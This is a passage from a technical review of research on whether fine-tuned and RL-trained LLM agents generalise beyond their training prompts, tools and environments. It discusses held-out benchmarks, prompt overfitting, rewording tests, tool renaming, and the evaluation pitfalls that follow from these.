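The improvement is modest but appears on every test, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on general data alone and tested it on knowledge, mathematics and programming, but they didn't report its scores on the held-out agent tasks. Given the AgentTuning result, that missing comparison is more important, because it would show how much of the rise from Llama 2's 27.2 to 41.7 could have come from ordinary conversations.

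In Chen and colleagues' scaling experiments on HotpotQA, performance rose from 7B to 13B to 70B with no sign of levelling off. The first quarter of the training data produced the largest gain, and each later quarter produced a smaller one. Chen and colleagues interpret the large early gain as evidence that a little agent data brings out abilities the model already has, but a model that was mainly learning the reply format would produce a similar curve.

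### Transfer between environments in 2026

Studies from 2026 start with much better instruction-tuned models, so a model is less likely to gain just by learning to give valid replies. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the most complete set of comparisons in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL in one environment at a time and tested it in all five: WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (a game of crafting Minecraft items). They averaged scores over eight attempts per task.

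| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

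The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. The second average falls to 1.7 points without BabyAI, where every model trained in another environment improved.

Some of the transfer looks like real skill. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. In an example Xi and colleagues use to explain the gain, the original model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar, whereas the tuned model searched for the key details and picked the right item. Both environments reward good searching, so the skill is transferable, but it is narrower than acting towards goals in general.

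Splitting by task gives a very different result. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. On its own, this result would be good reason to call the skill general.

Liu and colleagues obtained worse results with Llama 3.1 8B. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so they first trained it briefly in WebShop. RL on ALFWorld then raised its ALFWorld success rate by 47.2 percentage points but cut its WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%. For a second set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama on records from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. After that, training in any one of four environments lowered success in the other three.

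These declines partly reflect forgetting, because the preparatory fine-tuning had covered every test environment except Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Success in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to between 9.0% and 12.0%. Training in a similar environment did not prevent a decline either. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve moving and using objects, yet ALFWorld training cut success in ScienceWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, while Sokoban training cut it to 13.0%.

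Other studies report larger gains on some tests. In *SEAL* (2026), RL on BFCL tasks changed Qwen2.5 models' average scores on benchmarks with unfamiliar tools by only about one point, while a method that adapts the training environment along with the model raised Qwen2.5-7B from 16.7% to 26.3% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8B model for robots whose success on ALFWorld rose from 11.9% to 36.6% after training in a simulated museum and a simulated supermarket. The baseline was an earlier stage of the same model, after supervised fine-tuning, and may have been unusually low, since plain Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.6 on ALFWorld in Xi and colleagues' set-up.

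### Ways to misread a held-out score

The choice of baseline remains a problem with recent models. In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) retested public agent models on τ-bench and τ²-bench alongside plain Qwen3-8B, which averaged 26.4. Among the 8B agent models, MidTool-RL did about as well (27.0), LoopTool did worse (23.9), and three others scored between 30.2 and 39.6. Each model used its own prompt and call format, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the weak results. Hu and colleagues' own 8B model reached 62.7, but they note that one of the five groups of tasks had appeared in its training.

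A test procedure can also suit one model better than another. Qin and colleagues generated ToolLLaMA's training data with a search method that lets a model abandon a failing attempt and try another. When ToolLLaMA and its teacher, ChatGPT, both used this method at test time, ToolLLaMA passed 66.7% of tests and ChatGPT 64.8%. With ordinary ReAct prompting, ToolLLaMA passed 29.0% and ChatGPT 40.2%.

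Developers who test their own models can adjust prompts and settings until the model does well, and the advantage may disappear in someone else's set-up. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports 33.7 on τ²-bench for its version of Qwen3-8B. In Hu and colleagues' retest, an EnvFactory 8B model scored 26.7, against 25.0 for plain Qwen3-8B. The lower score doesn't prove that the developers tailored their prompt, because the two set-ups may differ in other ways too. Still, a score from one paper shouldn't be compared with a baseline from another.

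Tests presented as new may also overlap with the training data. *EnvScaler* (2026) describes a method for generating training environments automatically. *Agent World Model* (2026) found that models trained with this method scored lower than their counterparts without that training, by an average of 8.9 points on BFCL and 1.4 on MCP-Universe, another test of tool use. The trained models remained competitive on τ²-bench, but the paper suggests that some of the tasks from which EnvScaler builds its environments may overlap with that benchmark. *EnvScaler* did check whether its gains depended on similarity between training and test environments, and found that they mostly didn't, but it used BFCL's multi-turn tasks for this check rather than τ²-bench.

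Finally, a held-out environment may use the same interface as the training environments. Xi and colleagues' five environments all follow ReAct's pattern of thought, action and observation, so a model could carry over habits of replying without any skill at the tasks, and its held-out score would then overstate its general skill. A change of interface can instead make the score too low. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model trained there came to rely on the list. In WebShop, which provides no such list, its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The drop shows that the model depended on a feature of its training prompts, but not whether it would have shopped competently if given a list of actions.

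Splitting by environment changes the task and often the interface too, so either change could explain a gain or a loss. To separate the two effects, a test must keep the task and change only the prompt. AgentRefine retested Agent-FLAN this way.

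## Rewording the prompt while the task stays the same

A rewording test keeps the games, goals and rules for success from training and changes only how the prompt presents them.

### Building the test

An experimenter can reorder the parts of a prompt, change the labels and punctuation around them, or rewrite the sentences. Making one kind of change at a time is best. If a new prompt replaces labelled lines with prose and adds an introduction, and the score drops, the experimenter can't tell which change caused the drop.

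To check that a reworded prompt loses no information, an experimenter can match each part of the original to a part of the new version, then ask people whether the two mean the same. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) had three people compare 328 reworded ALFWorld goals with the originals. A majority accepted 324 (98.8%). The remaining problems all came from substituted words, such as "love apple" for tomato and "cackleberry" for egg. Such problems are too rare in the sample to explain a large drop in scores.

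Testing an untuned model with both prompts shows whether the new one is harder. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, where they renamed ALFWorld's actions in two ways. Untuned Qwen3-8B scored 46% with the original names and 47% and 52% with the two new sets, so the new names hadn't made the game harder. After supervised fine-tuning, the same model scored 51% with the original names but only 36.5% and 37.5% with the new ones.

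A rewording test can also miss a weakness if the prompt contains the same fact twice. Chen and Chen (2026) point out in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* that agents trained by RL on ALFWorld usually receive a list of currently possible actions at every step. The command "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears in that list only when the bowl is there, so an agent can find the bowl without reading the observation. A simple script that visited likely places in a fixed order and read only the list solved all 134 games in the unseen split.

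Chen and Chen also tested GiGPO-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B tuned by RL on ALFWorld. It solved 91.8% of these games normally and 74.6% when every observation was empty, but only 23.9% when the command list also contained false "take" commands. The false commands never occurred in training, which may explain part of that last drop. But a stable score after rewording only the observations would be weak evidence that GiGPO-7B understood the new wording. The experimenter would need to reword the command list as well or remove it.

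### Changing the order and layout

Aissi and colleagues ran the most detailed study of prompt layout. They used TWC-Medium, a household game in which the agent puts two or three objects where they belong, and a text version of BabyAI. They wrote four prompt formulations for training and testing, and kept a fifth for a final test.

| Formulation | Layout in the household game |
|---|---|
| $P_0$ | Labelled lines: possible actions, goal, observation, inventory (what the agent is carrying) |
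| $P_1$ | Labelled lines in another order: goal, inventory, observation, possible actions |
| $P_2$ | The order of $P_0$, with an opening and a closing tag around each part |
| $P_3$ | Continuous prose, with an introduction to the game |
| $P_4$ | New labels such as "What you see", a new order, and an introduction |

They trained each model with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, for 500,000 steps. In the main experiments they repeated this with five random seeds. The models did not write their commands freely. Instead, a program computed how probable the model found each available action $a$ given the prompt $p$, and turned these figures into a policy:

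$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(a \mid p)^{1/|a|}}{\sum_{a' \in A} \mathbb{P}(a' \mid p)^{1/|a'|}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the action, and the exponent keeps long commands from scoring lower just because of their length. The agent always picks an action from the set $A$, so it can't fail by writing its reply in the wrong format, and any drop in performance under a new prompt comes from choosing different actions.

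After training on $P_0$ alone, two Flan-T5 models (78 million and 780 million parameters) succeeded in more than 90% of the household games under that prompt, and GPT-Neo 1.3B succeeded in nearly 85%. Under other prompts, success fell by more than 30% in the worst cases, the prose prompt in the household game and the tagged prompt in BabyAI. Training on one of the other formulations instead of $P_0$ also produced prompt overfitting.

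Aissi and colleagues tested two larger models on the household game only:

| Trained on $P_0$ | $P_0$ | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Llama did worst under $P_1$, which mainly changes the order of the parts, and best with prose. Flan-T5 did best under $P_1$ and worst with prose. Testing only $P_1$ would have suggested that rewording barely affects Flan-T5, while testing only $P_3$ would have ranked it below Llama. It is therefore worth testing several formulations, even when one seems obviously the hardest.

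These figures also show that both models kept most of their success. Unfortunately there are no scores for Llama 7B before tuning, so we don't know how much better it had become under each prompt. Scores for the smaller models, averaged over all four formulations, give some idea:

| Model and game | Untuned | Tuned on $P_0$ | Tuned on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M, household | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
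| Flan-T5 780M, household | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flan-T5 78M, BabyAI | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Flan-T5 780M, BabyAI | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

In the household game, training under a single prompt clearly helped under the others too. The 780M model's average score more than doubled, even though the training prompt was only one of the four averaged. The gains carried over much less in BabyAI. Training the 780M model on all four prompts instead of one added another 22 points in BabyAI, compared with 4 in the household game. Aissi and colleagues note that BabyAI requires more exploration and relies less on common sense, so the models may have had less common-sense knowledge to use when the layout changed.

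Success rates may understate the effect of a new prompt, because an agent can reach the goal by a worse route. In one example, the 780M model alternated between the same two actions four times before finishing its task under $P_2$. It took the fewest steps under the prompt it was trained on.

### The layout inside the model

Aissi and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. A language model turns its prompt into vectors, called hidden states, before it produces any output. Let $s$ be a situation, meaning a goal together with an observation, and let $z_i^s$ be the vector for that situation under formulation $P_i$. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers computed two averages over a set of situations $\Gamma$:

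$$\text{Intra}(P_i) = \frac{1}{|\Gamma|^2 - |\Gamma|} \sum_{s \neq s'} \cos(z_i^s, z_i^{s'}), \qquad \text{Inter}(P_i, P_j) = \frac{1}{|\Gamma|} \sum_{s} \cos(z_i^s, z_j^s)$$

"Intra" compares different situations in the same layout, and "Inter" compares the same situation in different layouts. In the household game, Intra was higher, whereas Inter would be higher if a model mainly represented the content.

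| Model | Untuned: Intra / Inter | Tuned on $P_0$: Intra / Inter | With contrastive loss: Intra / Inter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.992 / 0.376 | 0.991 / 0.382 | 0.907 / 0.806 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 0.998 / 0.469 | 0.997 / 0.458 | 0.939 / 0.812 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.995 / 0.552 | 0.994 / 0.539 | 0.994 / 0.940 |

The figures don't quite support Aissi and colleagues' conclusion that the models capture more about the formulation than about the content, and that this is further evidence of prompt overfitting. The vectors clustered by layout before any tuning, and tuning barely changed them, so RL can't have caused the clustering. Training on all four prompts also left the clusters in place (Inter was 0.371 for the 78M model), even though it made success in the household game roughly equal across the prompts. An Intra value near 1 doesn't mean that the content is missing, either. The 78M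 model won over 90% of its games under $P_0$ with a value of 0.991, so the small differences between its vectors must have carried enough information to choose well.

The clustering may still help explain why models overfit to prompts so easily. If a model represents the same kitchen very differently under two prompt layouts, there is no particular reason to expect a habit learned in one layout to appear in the other.

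This idea led Aissi and colleagues to add a contrastive loss, a penalty on hidden states that group by layout. For a situation $s$ and a different situation $s'$, the penalty is

$$C^{(i,j)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\lVert z_i^s - z_j^s \rVert^2 - \lVert z_i^s - z_i^{s'} \rVert^2 + 1,\; 0\right)\right]$$

The first distance is between two formulations of the same situation, and the second is between two situations in the same formulation. The penalty is zero when the first distance is smaller than the second by at least 1. Training minimises the ordinary PPO loss plus 0.5 times the average penalty over all pairs of formulations. The agent still plays and earns rewards only under $P_0$. It sees $P_1$ to $P_3$ only as other ways of writing a situation.

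The fifth prompt, $P_4$, was new to every model. Success rates under it in the household game were higher with the contrastive loss than after ordinary RL on all four earlier prompts:

| Model | RL on $P_0$ to $P_3$ | RL on $P_0$ with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.66 | 0.76 |

On the questions about household objects, the contrastive loss raised accuracy at choosing a suitable object from 49.0% with ordinary tuning to 63.2%, and accuracy at counting from 13.4% to 51.6%. Learning to recognise a situation in any layout apparently helped the model use its content.

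The method's success is less clear outside this game. In BabyAI, the 780M model did slightly worse with the contrastive loss than with ordinary training on four prompts (0.82 against 0.85), and GPT-Neo's performance fell under the prose prompt. $P_4$ is also not entirely new, since it has the same introduction as $P_3$. Most importantly for agents of the size now in use, Aissi and colleagues found prompt overfitting at 7B but tried the contrastive loss only on models with 78 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether it works at 7B.

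### Rewording the goal

Users are more likely to reword their request than to rearrange the whole prompt. ALFWorld's goals come from just twelve sentence patterns, such as "put a [item] in [place]", which the agent meets in both training and testing. Kim and colleagues took 226 of these goals and reworded each in 29 ways. They left the game, the possible actions and the condition for success untouched, and they varied the phrasing of the request separately from the names of the objects:

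| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| None | put a book in sidetable |
| Request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
| Objects, with a word added | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Objects, with a synonym | put a novel in the end table |

GiGPO-7B's success rate fell from 95.8% on the original goals to 61.8% on the reworded ones. Untuned Qwen3-14B fell from 82.1% to 60.1%, so the tuned model's lead of almost 14 points shrank to less than 2. Rewording also changed the ranking of training methods. A 7B model tuned with PPO beat one tuned with GRPO, a related algorithm, by about 10 points on the original goals but lost to it by 1 point on the reworded ones.

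Synonyms caused nearly all of the drop in performance. The first column of figures below includes goals whose request was reworded but whose object names stayed the same.

| Model | Same object names | Word added | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 22.5 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
| PPO-7B | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
| GRPO-7B | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
| GiGPO-7B | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |

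GiGPO-7B performed well on polite questions and other new phrasings, so it evidently hadn't memorised the twelve sentence patterns. But it depended heavily on the exact names of objects. Its advantage over untuned Qwen2.5-7B was 67 points with the original names and only 8 with synonyms.

To test whether RL had made the models forget what the synonyms mean, Kim and colleagues asked them to match each synonym to an object in the full list of ALFWorld's labels. The 7B models got nearly 80% right, where random guessing would get about 1%, and tuning made almost no difference. The failure occurred during play. When tuned agents saw the target, they took it in over 90% of cases if the goal used its original name, but in only 20% to 56% if the goal used a synonym. For example, a tuned agent asked for a novel might see a book and not take it.

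Continuing to search can be reasonable, because the agent has seen only part of the house and an object labelled "novel" could be in the next drawer. The rewording therefore makes the game somewhat harder even for a skilled agent, which must decide when to stop looking for a better match. Untuned Qwen3-14B also did much worse with synonyms, but it still succeeded more than twice as often as GiGPO-7B, so the added difficulty doesn't fully explain the tuned model's sharp drop.

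Kim and colleagues also wrote a program that compares the words in the goal with the objects seen so far, waits until a better match seems unlikely, and then puts the game's own label into the goal. This raised GiGPO-7B's success on goals with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6% without changing the model. The model had therefore kept much of its ability to search the house and carry out the task, but it usually needed the original names to do so.

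The pattern was similar in ScienceWorld. Agents scored 50.9 with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the request changed, and 29.9 with synonyms for the objects.

### Rewording the commands

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) changed the commands that the agent has to write. They suspected that earlier agent tuning taught models to memorise which action follows which observation. They chose ALFWorld because it is in the training data for both Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, another collection of agent training records. All the models compared were versions of Llama 3 8B, so this Agent-FLAN model is newer than the Llama 2 model with the same name.

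Their own model, AgentRefine, learned from corrected mistakes instead. A strong language model invented a variety of environments and tasks and produced attempts at them. When an attempt contained an error, the environment's feedback pointed it out and the strong model corrected its action. The training records keep both the error and the correction, but the loss covers only the good steps. If $m_i$ is 0 for a mistaken response and 1 for any other, training maximises

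$$\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_i)$$

The model thus receives the mistake and the feedback as context, and is trained to produce the recovery but not the mistake. An ablation by Fu and colleagues supports this design. Scores on most tasks fell when they left out the corrections, and also when they trained the model on the mistaken steps.

The table shows success rates on ALFWorld under five changes to the prompt. The examples in the prompt changed along with the instructions, so they stayed consistent with the new commands.

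| Change | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| 1. "clean", "cool" or "heat [object] with [appliance]" becomes "... using [appliance]" | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| 2. "go to [place]" becomes "move to [place]" | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| 3. "take [object] from [place]" becomes "from [place] take [object]" | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| 4. The space between an item's name and number disappears | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
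| 5. Retraining without ALFWorld data | 5.9 | 1.5 | 44.8 |

Untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 21% throughout.

Changing "with" to "using" lowered Agent-FLAN's success rate by 46 points, roughly its whole advantage over the untuned model. Only three of ALFWorld's six task types need the changed commands, so even an agent that ignored the change could have completed the others. Agent-FLAN's average progress through the tasks fell much less, from 79.7% to 58.8%, possibly because many of its runs went well until the agent had to heat, cool or clean something.

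Across the four rewordings, AgentGym averaged 37.5% and Agent-FLAN 38.2%. Both still scored well above the untuned model but lost more than half of their lead over it. Prompt overfitting accounts for much, but not all, of their gains on ALFWorld.

For the fifth change, Fu and colleagues removed the ALFWorld records from the training data and retrained the models, which is not a rewording. AgentRefine and the untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct had no ALFWorld records to remove, so their original scores are repeated. For the other two models, this is a held-out test. They scored 5.9% and 1.5%, much worse than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so tuning on other environments had damaged an ability that the model already had. This result is important, but it shouldn't be included in an average meant to measure sensitivity to wording.

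AgentRefine's stable scores are only limited evidence of general skill, because it had no training prompt for ALFWorld. The other two models trained on the prompt in the original row, and each change takes them away from it. For AgentRefine, every row was about equally unfamiliar, so one wouldn't expect its score to fall. The untuned model was stable for the same reason. A matching test would reword the prompts of the invented environments AgentRefine trained on. The level of AgentRefine's scores is better evidence, since under changes 1 and 3 it beat both models that had trained on the game by more than 20 points.

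In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) obtained similar stability without tuning the agent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct made five attempts at each task, and a separate reward model, trained to predict how well an attempt will turn out, selected one. Success ranged from 48.5% to 54.5% across the same conditions. Five attempts use more compute than one, so the results aren't directly comparable with AgentRefine's. The reward model had also trained on ALFWorld. Xia and colleagues report exactly the original score for the fifth change, which suggests that they did not retrain the reward model without that data.

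Besides claiming that AgentRefine is robust to rewording, Fu and colleagues argue that learning to correct mistakes makes an agent better at new tasks in general. Xia and colleagues compare AgentRefine's scores with the untuned model's, this time counting partial progress. Jericho is a set of text adventures, and PDDL is a set of planning puzzles. An asterisk means that the model had trained on that environment.

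| Environment | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 51.1 | 76.9* | 79.7* | 63.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 48.5 | 47.3* | 10.9 | 42.6 |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 61.4* | 35.3 | 50.4 |
| Jericho | 22.5 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 32.3 |
| PDDL | 37.7 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 37.8 |

AgentRefine did far better than Agent-FLAN on all four environments that were new to both. But it scored below the untuned model on ScienceWorld and BabyAI, and no better on PDDL. Without ALFWorld, AgentRefine averages 40.8 and the untuned model 40.2. The comparison with Agent-FLAN exaggerates AgentRefine's general skill, because Agent-FLAN had fallen to about half the untuned model's score. Training on corrected mistakes avoided most of that drop and brought gains on ALFWorld and Jericho. But AgentRefine didn't beat the untuned model on most of the new tasks, so the results don't support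 the claim that it improves agents in general.

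## Renaming tools and changing their definitions

Developers can rename a tool, rewrite its description or add similar tools at any time. Changing only one part of a tool definition shows how much an agent depends on that part.

### Editing one part at a time

Qi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the conversion rate from euros to dollars on 1 January 2022. The prompt lists three currency tools, but only one accepts a date. Its definition, slightly simplified, is:

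```
{"name": "currency_conversion.get_rate",
 "description": "Get the conversion rate between two currencies at a given date.",
 "parameters": {"from_currency": "string", "to_currency": "string",
                "date": "string, default: current date"}}
```

The table shows five ways to edit this definition or the list around it. The change of default is an invented addition.

| Part changed | Before | After | What the edit tests |
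|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `currency_conversion.get_rate` | `fx_historical_lookup` | Finding a tool by its description and copying an unfamiliar name |
| Description | Conversion rate between two currencies | "Foreign exchange mid-market reference rate" | Recognising the same function in other words |
| Parameter names | `from_currency`, `to_currency`, `date` | `source_unit`, `target_unit`, `temporal_ref` | Filling in arguments from their descriptions |
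| Default value | Current date | 1 January 2020 | Noticing that a request for today's rate now needs a date |
| Other tools | Two other currency tools | Adds `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast` | Rejecting a tool with a similar name |

All of these edits except the change of default keep the right decision the same. They differ from Lv and colleagues' test in which a familiar tool's description forbids its old use. Qi and colleagues made them to about 1,000 requests and measured how often two general-purpose models got the call wrong:

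| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 19.4% |
| Tool name | 50.4% | 47.5% |
| Description | 31.5% | 29.3% |
| Added tools | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Parameter names (including wrong arguments) | 46.1% | 43.4% |
| Tool name, description and parameter names (including wrong arguments) | 59.6% | 56.8% |

The last two rows also include calls to the right tool with wrong arguments, which made up 24% to 28% of all calls to the right tool. Llama 3.1 8B must therefore have picked the wrong tool in roughly 25% to 29% of cases after the parameters changed, not far above its normal rate. After all three edits, it picked the wrong tool in about 44% to 47% of cases, no more often than when only the name changed. Renaming the tool therefore caused most of the additional wrong choices.

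Renaming the tool is the cleanest of these tests because the description stays the same. In the other tests, some of the rewritten descriptions are vaguer than the originals. For example, an email tool becomes `notify_relay`, which delivers a message "through a communication channel", and neither the new name nor the new description mentions email.

### Misspelled, random and swapped names

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*, tested more drastic changes to names. Their benchmark has 105 requests and 568 tools, and four levels of noise:

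- Slight noise misspells names by inserting, deleting or replacing up to a third of their characters.
- Medium noise reverses names or replaces them with random strings.
- Heavy noise swaps names between tools or between parameters, and sometimes adds a new required parameter.
- Union noise combines a change to tool names with a change to parameters.

At the first three levels, half of the test cases alter tool names and the other half alter only parameters. The tools' descriptions stay intact. The table shows how often each model chose the right tool. ToolLLaMA and NexusRaven are tuned for tool calls. The figures for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are general-purpose models, come from Lee and colleagues.

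| Model | Original names | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA 7B, version 2 | 70.5 | 65.7 | 59.5 | 46.7 | 43.8 |
| NexusRaven 13B, version 2 | 73.3 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 48.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 47.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 84.3 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| Humans | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

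The scores of three university students barely changed, so the descriptions evidently contained enough information to choose well. Slight misspellings still cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 58.1% to 37.1%. Misspelled parameters probably contributed to this drop, along with misspelled tool names. If the parameters had no effect on its choice of tool, the model would have been right in only about 16% of the cases with misspelled tool names, even though half of the tools in those cases kept their original names.

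Some of these errors may come from miscopying a tool's name rather than misunderstanding the tool. GPT-4 corrected the tool name `predOict_aTge` to `predict_age`, and the scorer marked the call wrong. Ye and colleagues found that such corrections caused 29% of GPT-4's errors in choosing tools at the slight level. Lee and colleagues don't report the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, so we don't know how often it identified the right tool but failed to copy its name.

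Swapped names are a better test of whether a model reads descriptions, because a model that relied on names alone would almost always choose the wrong tool. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.6% under heavy noise, well above its scores with misspelled or random names, so it must have used the descriptions to some extent. It seems to have had separate trouble with strings that don't look like tool names. ToolLLaMA showed the opposite pattern, losing 24 points under heavy noise but only 5 under slight noise. Tuning may have taught it to trust meaningful names, but it also has an older base model, so this comparison can't show whether tuning was the cause.

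Uninformative names also hurt agents more with some tools than with others. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), agents did slightly worse on one dataset and failed badly on two others when every function was called "func" plus a number.

Ye and colleagues also tried to make a model more robust by training it on noisy names. They used their method, RoTTuning, to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on 22,747 examples, nearly half of them with noise. The resulting model chose the right tool in 76.2% of cases with the original names and 65.2% under heavy noise. But they generated the training requests from the test requests and used the same kinds of noise as in the test.

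Qi and colleagues tested the same method more stringently. RoTTuning cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong tool choices from 50.4% to 35.3% when tools were renamed. But it raised the rate from 31.5% to 35.2% when descriptions were changed, and from 38.0% to 43.1% when the prompt included similar tools. The model got better at handling strange names, but not at using definitions in general.

### Training a model to ignore names

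*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that models tuned for tool calls could do very well on one benchmark and badly on another. It compares Salesforce's xLAM-7B-fc with two other such models, one of them with 20 billion parameters. xLAM-7B-fc had the best scores of the three on BFCL (79.4), API-Bank (72.5) and ToolAlpaca's test set (59.0). But on NexusRaven's test set it scored 57.5, while the other two scored 68.4 and 75.1.

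Lin and colleagues attribute this inconsistency mainly to models doing well when a benchmark's naming conventions resemble those in their training data. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so these scores don't establish the cause. To test the explanation more directly, the researchers replaced all function and parameter names in Seal-Tools, another tool-calling benchmark, with random strings. The accuracy of a smaller model, xLAM-1B-fc, dropped sharply, although the descriptions still contained all the information it needed.

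Their remedy, function masking, makes names useless during training. It has four steps:

1. Replace each function name with a random string.
2. Replace each parameter name with a random string.
3. Randomise the default values and move them into the parameters' descriptions.
4. Put the new strings into the answer that the model learns to produce.

Here is an invented example, with the definition and the expected call before and after masking:

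```
Before:
{"name": "get_rate", "description": "Get a currency's exchange rate.",
 "parameters": {"currency": "Currency code", "date": "Date of the rate"},
 "defaults": {"date": "today"}}
{"name": "get_rate", "arguments": {"currency": "USD"}}

After:
{"name": "kX7q", "description": "Get a currency's exchange rate.",
 "parameters": {"w2": "Currency code", "p9": "Date of the rate. Default: 2019-03-04"}}
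{"name": "kX7q", "arguments": {"w2": "USD"}}
```

The string "kX7q" has no connection to currencies, so the model can learn to produce the right call only by matching the request to the description and copying the string. Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 examples in which the right function was missing and the correct answer was an empty list. Without these examples, training on tool calls made models more likely to call a function when none was suitable.

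The table shows F1 scores for choosing the right function with the right arguments. F1 penalises both wrong and missing calls. According to Lin and colleagues, xLAM-7B-fc and the masked DeepSeek model have the same base model and were trained on the same 60,000 examples.

| Test | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, untuned | xLAM-7B-fc | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, masked | Qwen2-7B, untuned | Hammer-7B (Qwen2, masked) |
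|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 56.7 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 85.8 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 39.6 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 66.4 |
| ToolAlpaca | 20.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Seal-Tools | 65.5 | 76.9 | 93.2 | 77.5 | 91.7 |
| NexusRaven | 46.5 | 57.5 | 83.4 | 63.5 | 77.4 |

The masked DeepSeek model beat xLAM-7B-fc by 26 points on NexusRaven but scored 4 to 6 points lower on API-Bank. The NexusRaven result is good evidence for the whole training recipe, but it doesn't show how much masking contributed, because the 7,500 extra examples could also have helped.

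Lin and colleagues varied the amount of masking separately, but only on a 1.5B model trained on Seal-Tools. More masking slowed the model's progress on Seal-Tools and improved its results on API-Bank. This supports their explanation, although the masked 7B model scored lower than xLAM on API-Bank.

Even without masking, tuning had some general benefit. xLAM-7B-fc outscored its own base model on every test, by 11 points on NexusRaven.

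Hammer lost much less accuracy than xLAM-1B-fc when the tools in Seal-Tools had random names. But Hammer had trained on random names, so this test resembled its training prompts. A fairer comparison would use new, meaningful names, such as `fx_historical_lookup`.

### Choosing names that suit the model

Lee and colleagues take the opposite approach and rename the tools to suit the model. Their method, PA-Tool, gives each tool whichever of the model's own 32 suggested names has the most near-duplicates. For a suggestion $s_i$, that number is:

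$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\left[d(s_i, s_j) \leq 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest suggestion. PA-Tool renames parameters the same way. The surrounding program keeps a list of the original names, so neither the model nor the tools need to change.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools. For comparison, they had two people with software engineering backgrounds choose more intuitive names.

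| Model and names | Similar tools | User scenarios | No suitable tool | Several tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 61.5 | 73.9 | 53.5 | 78.7 |
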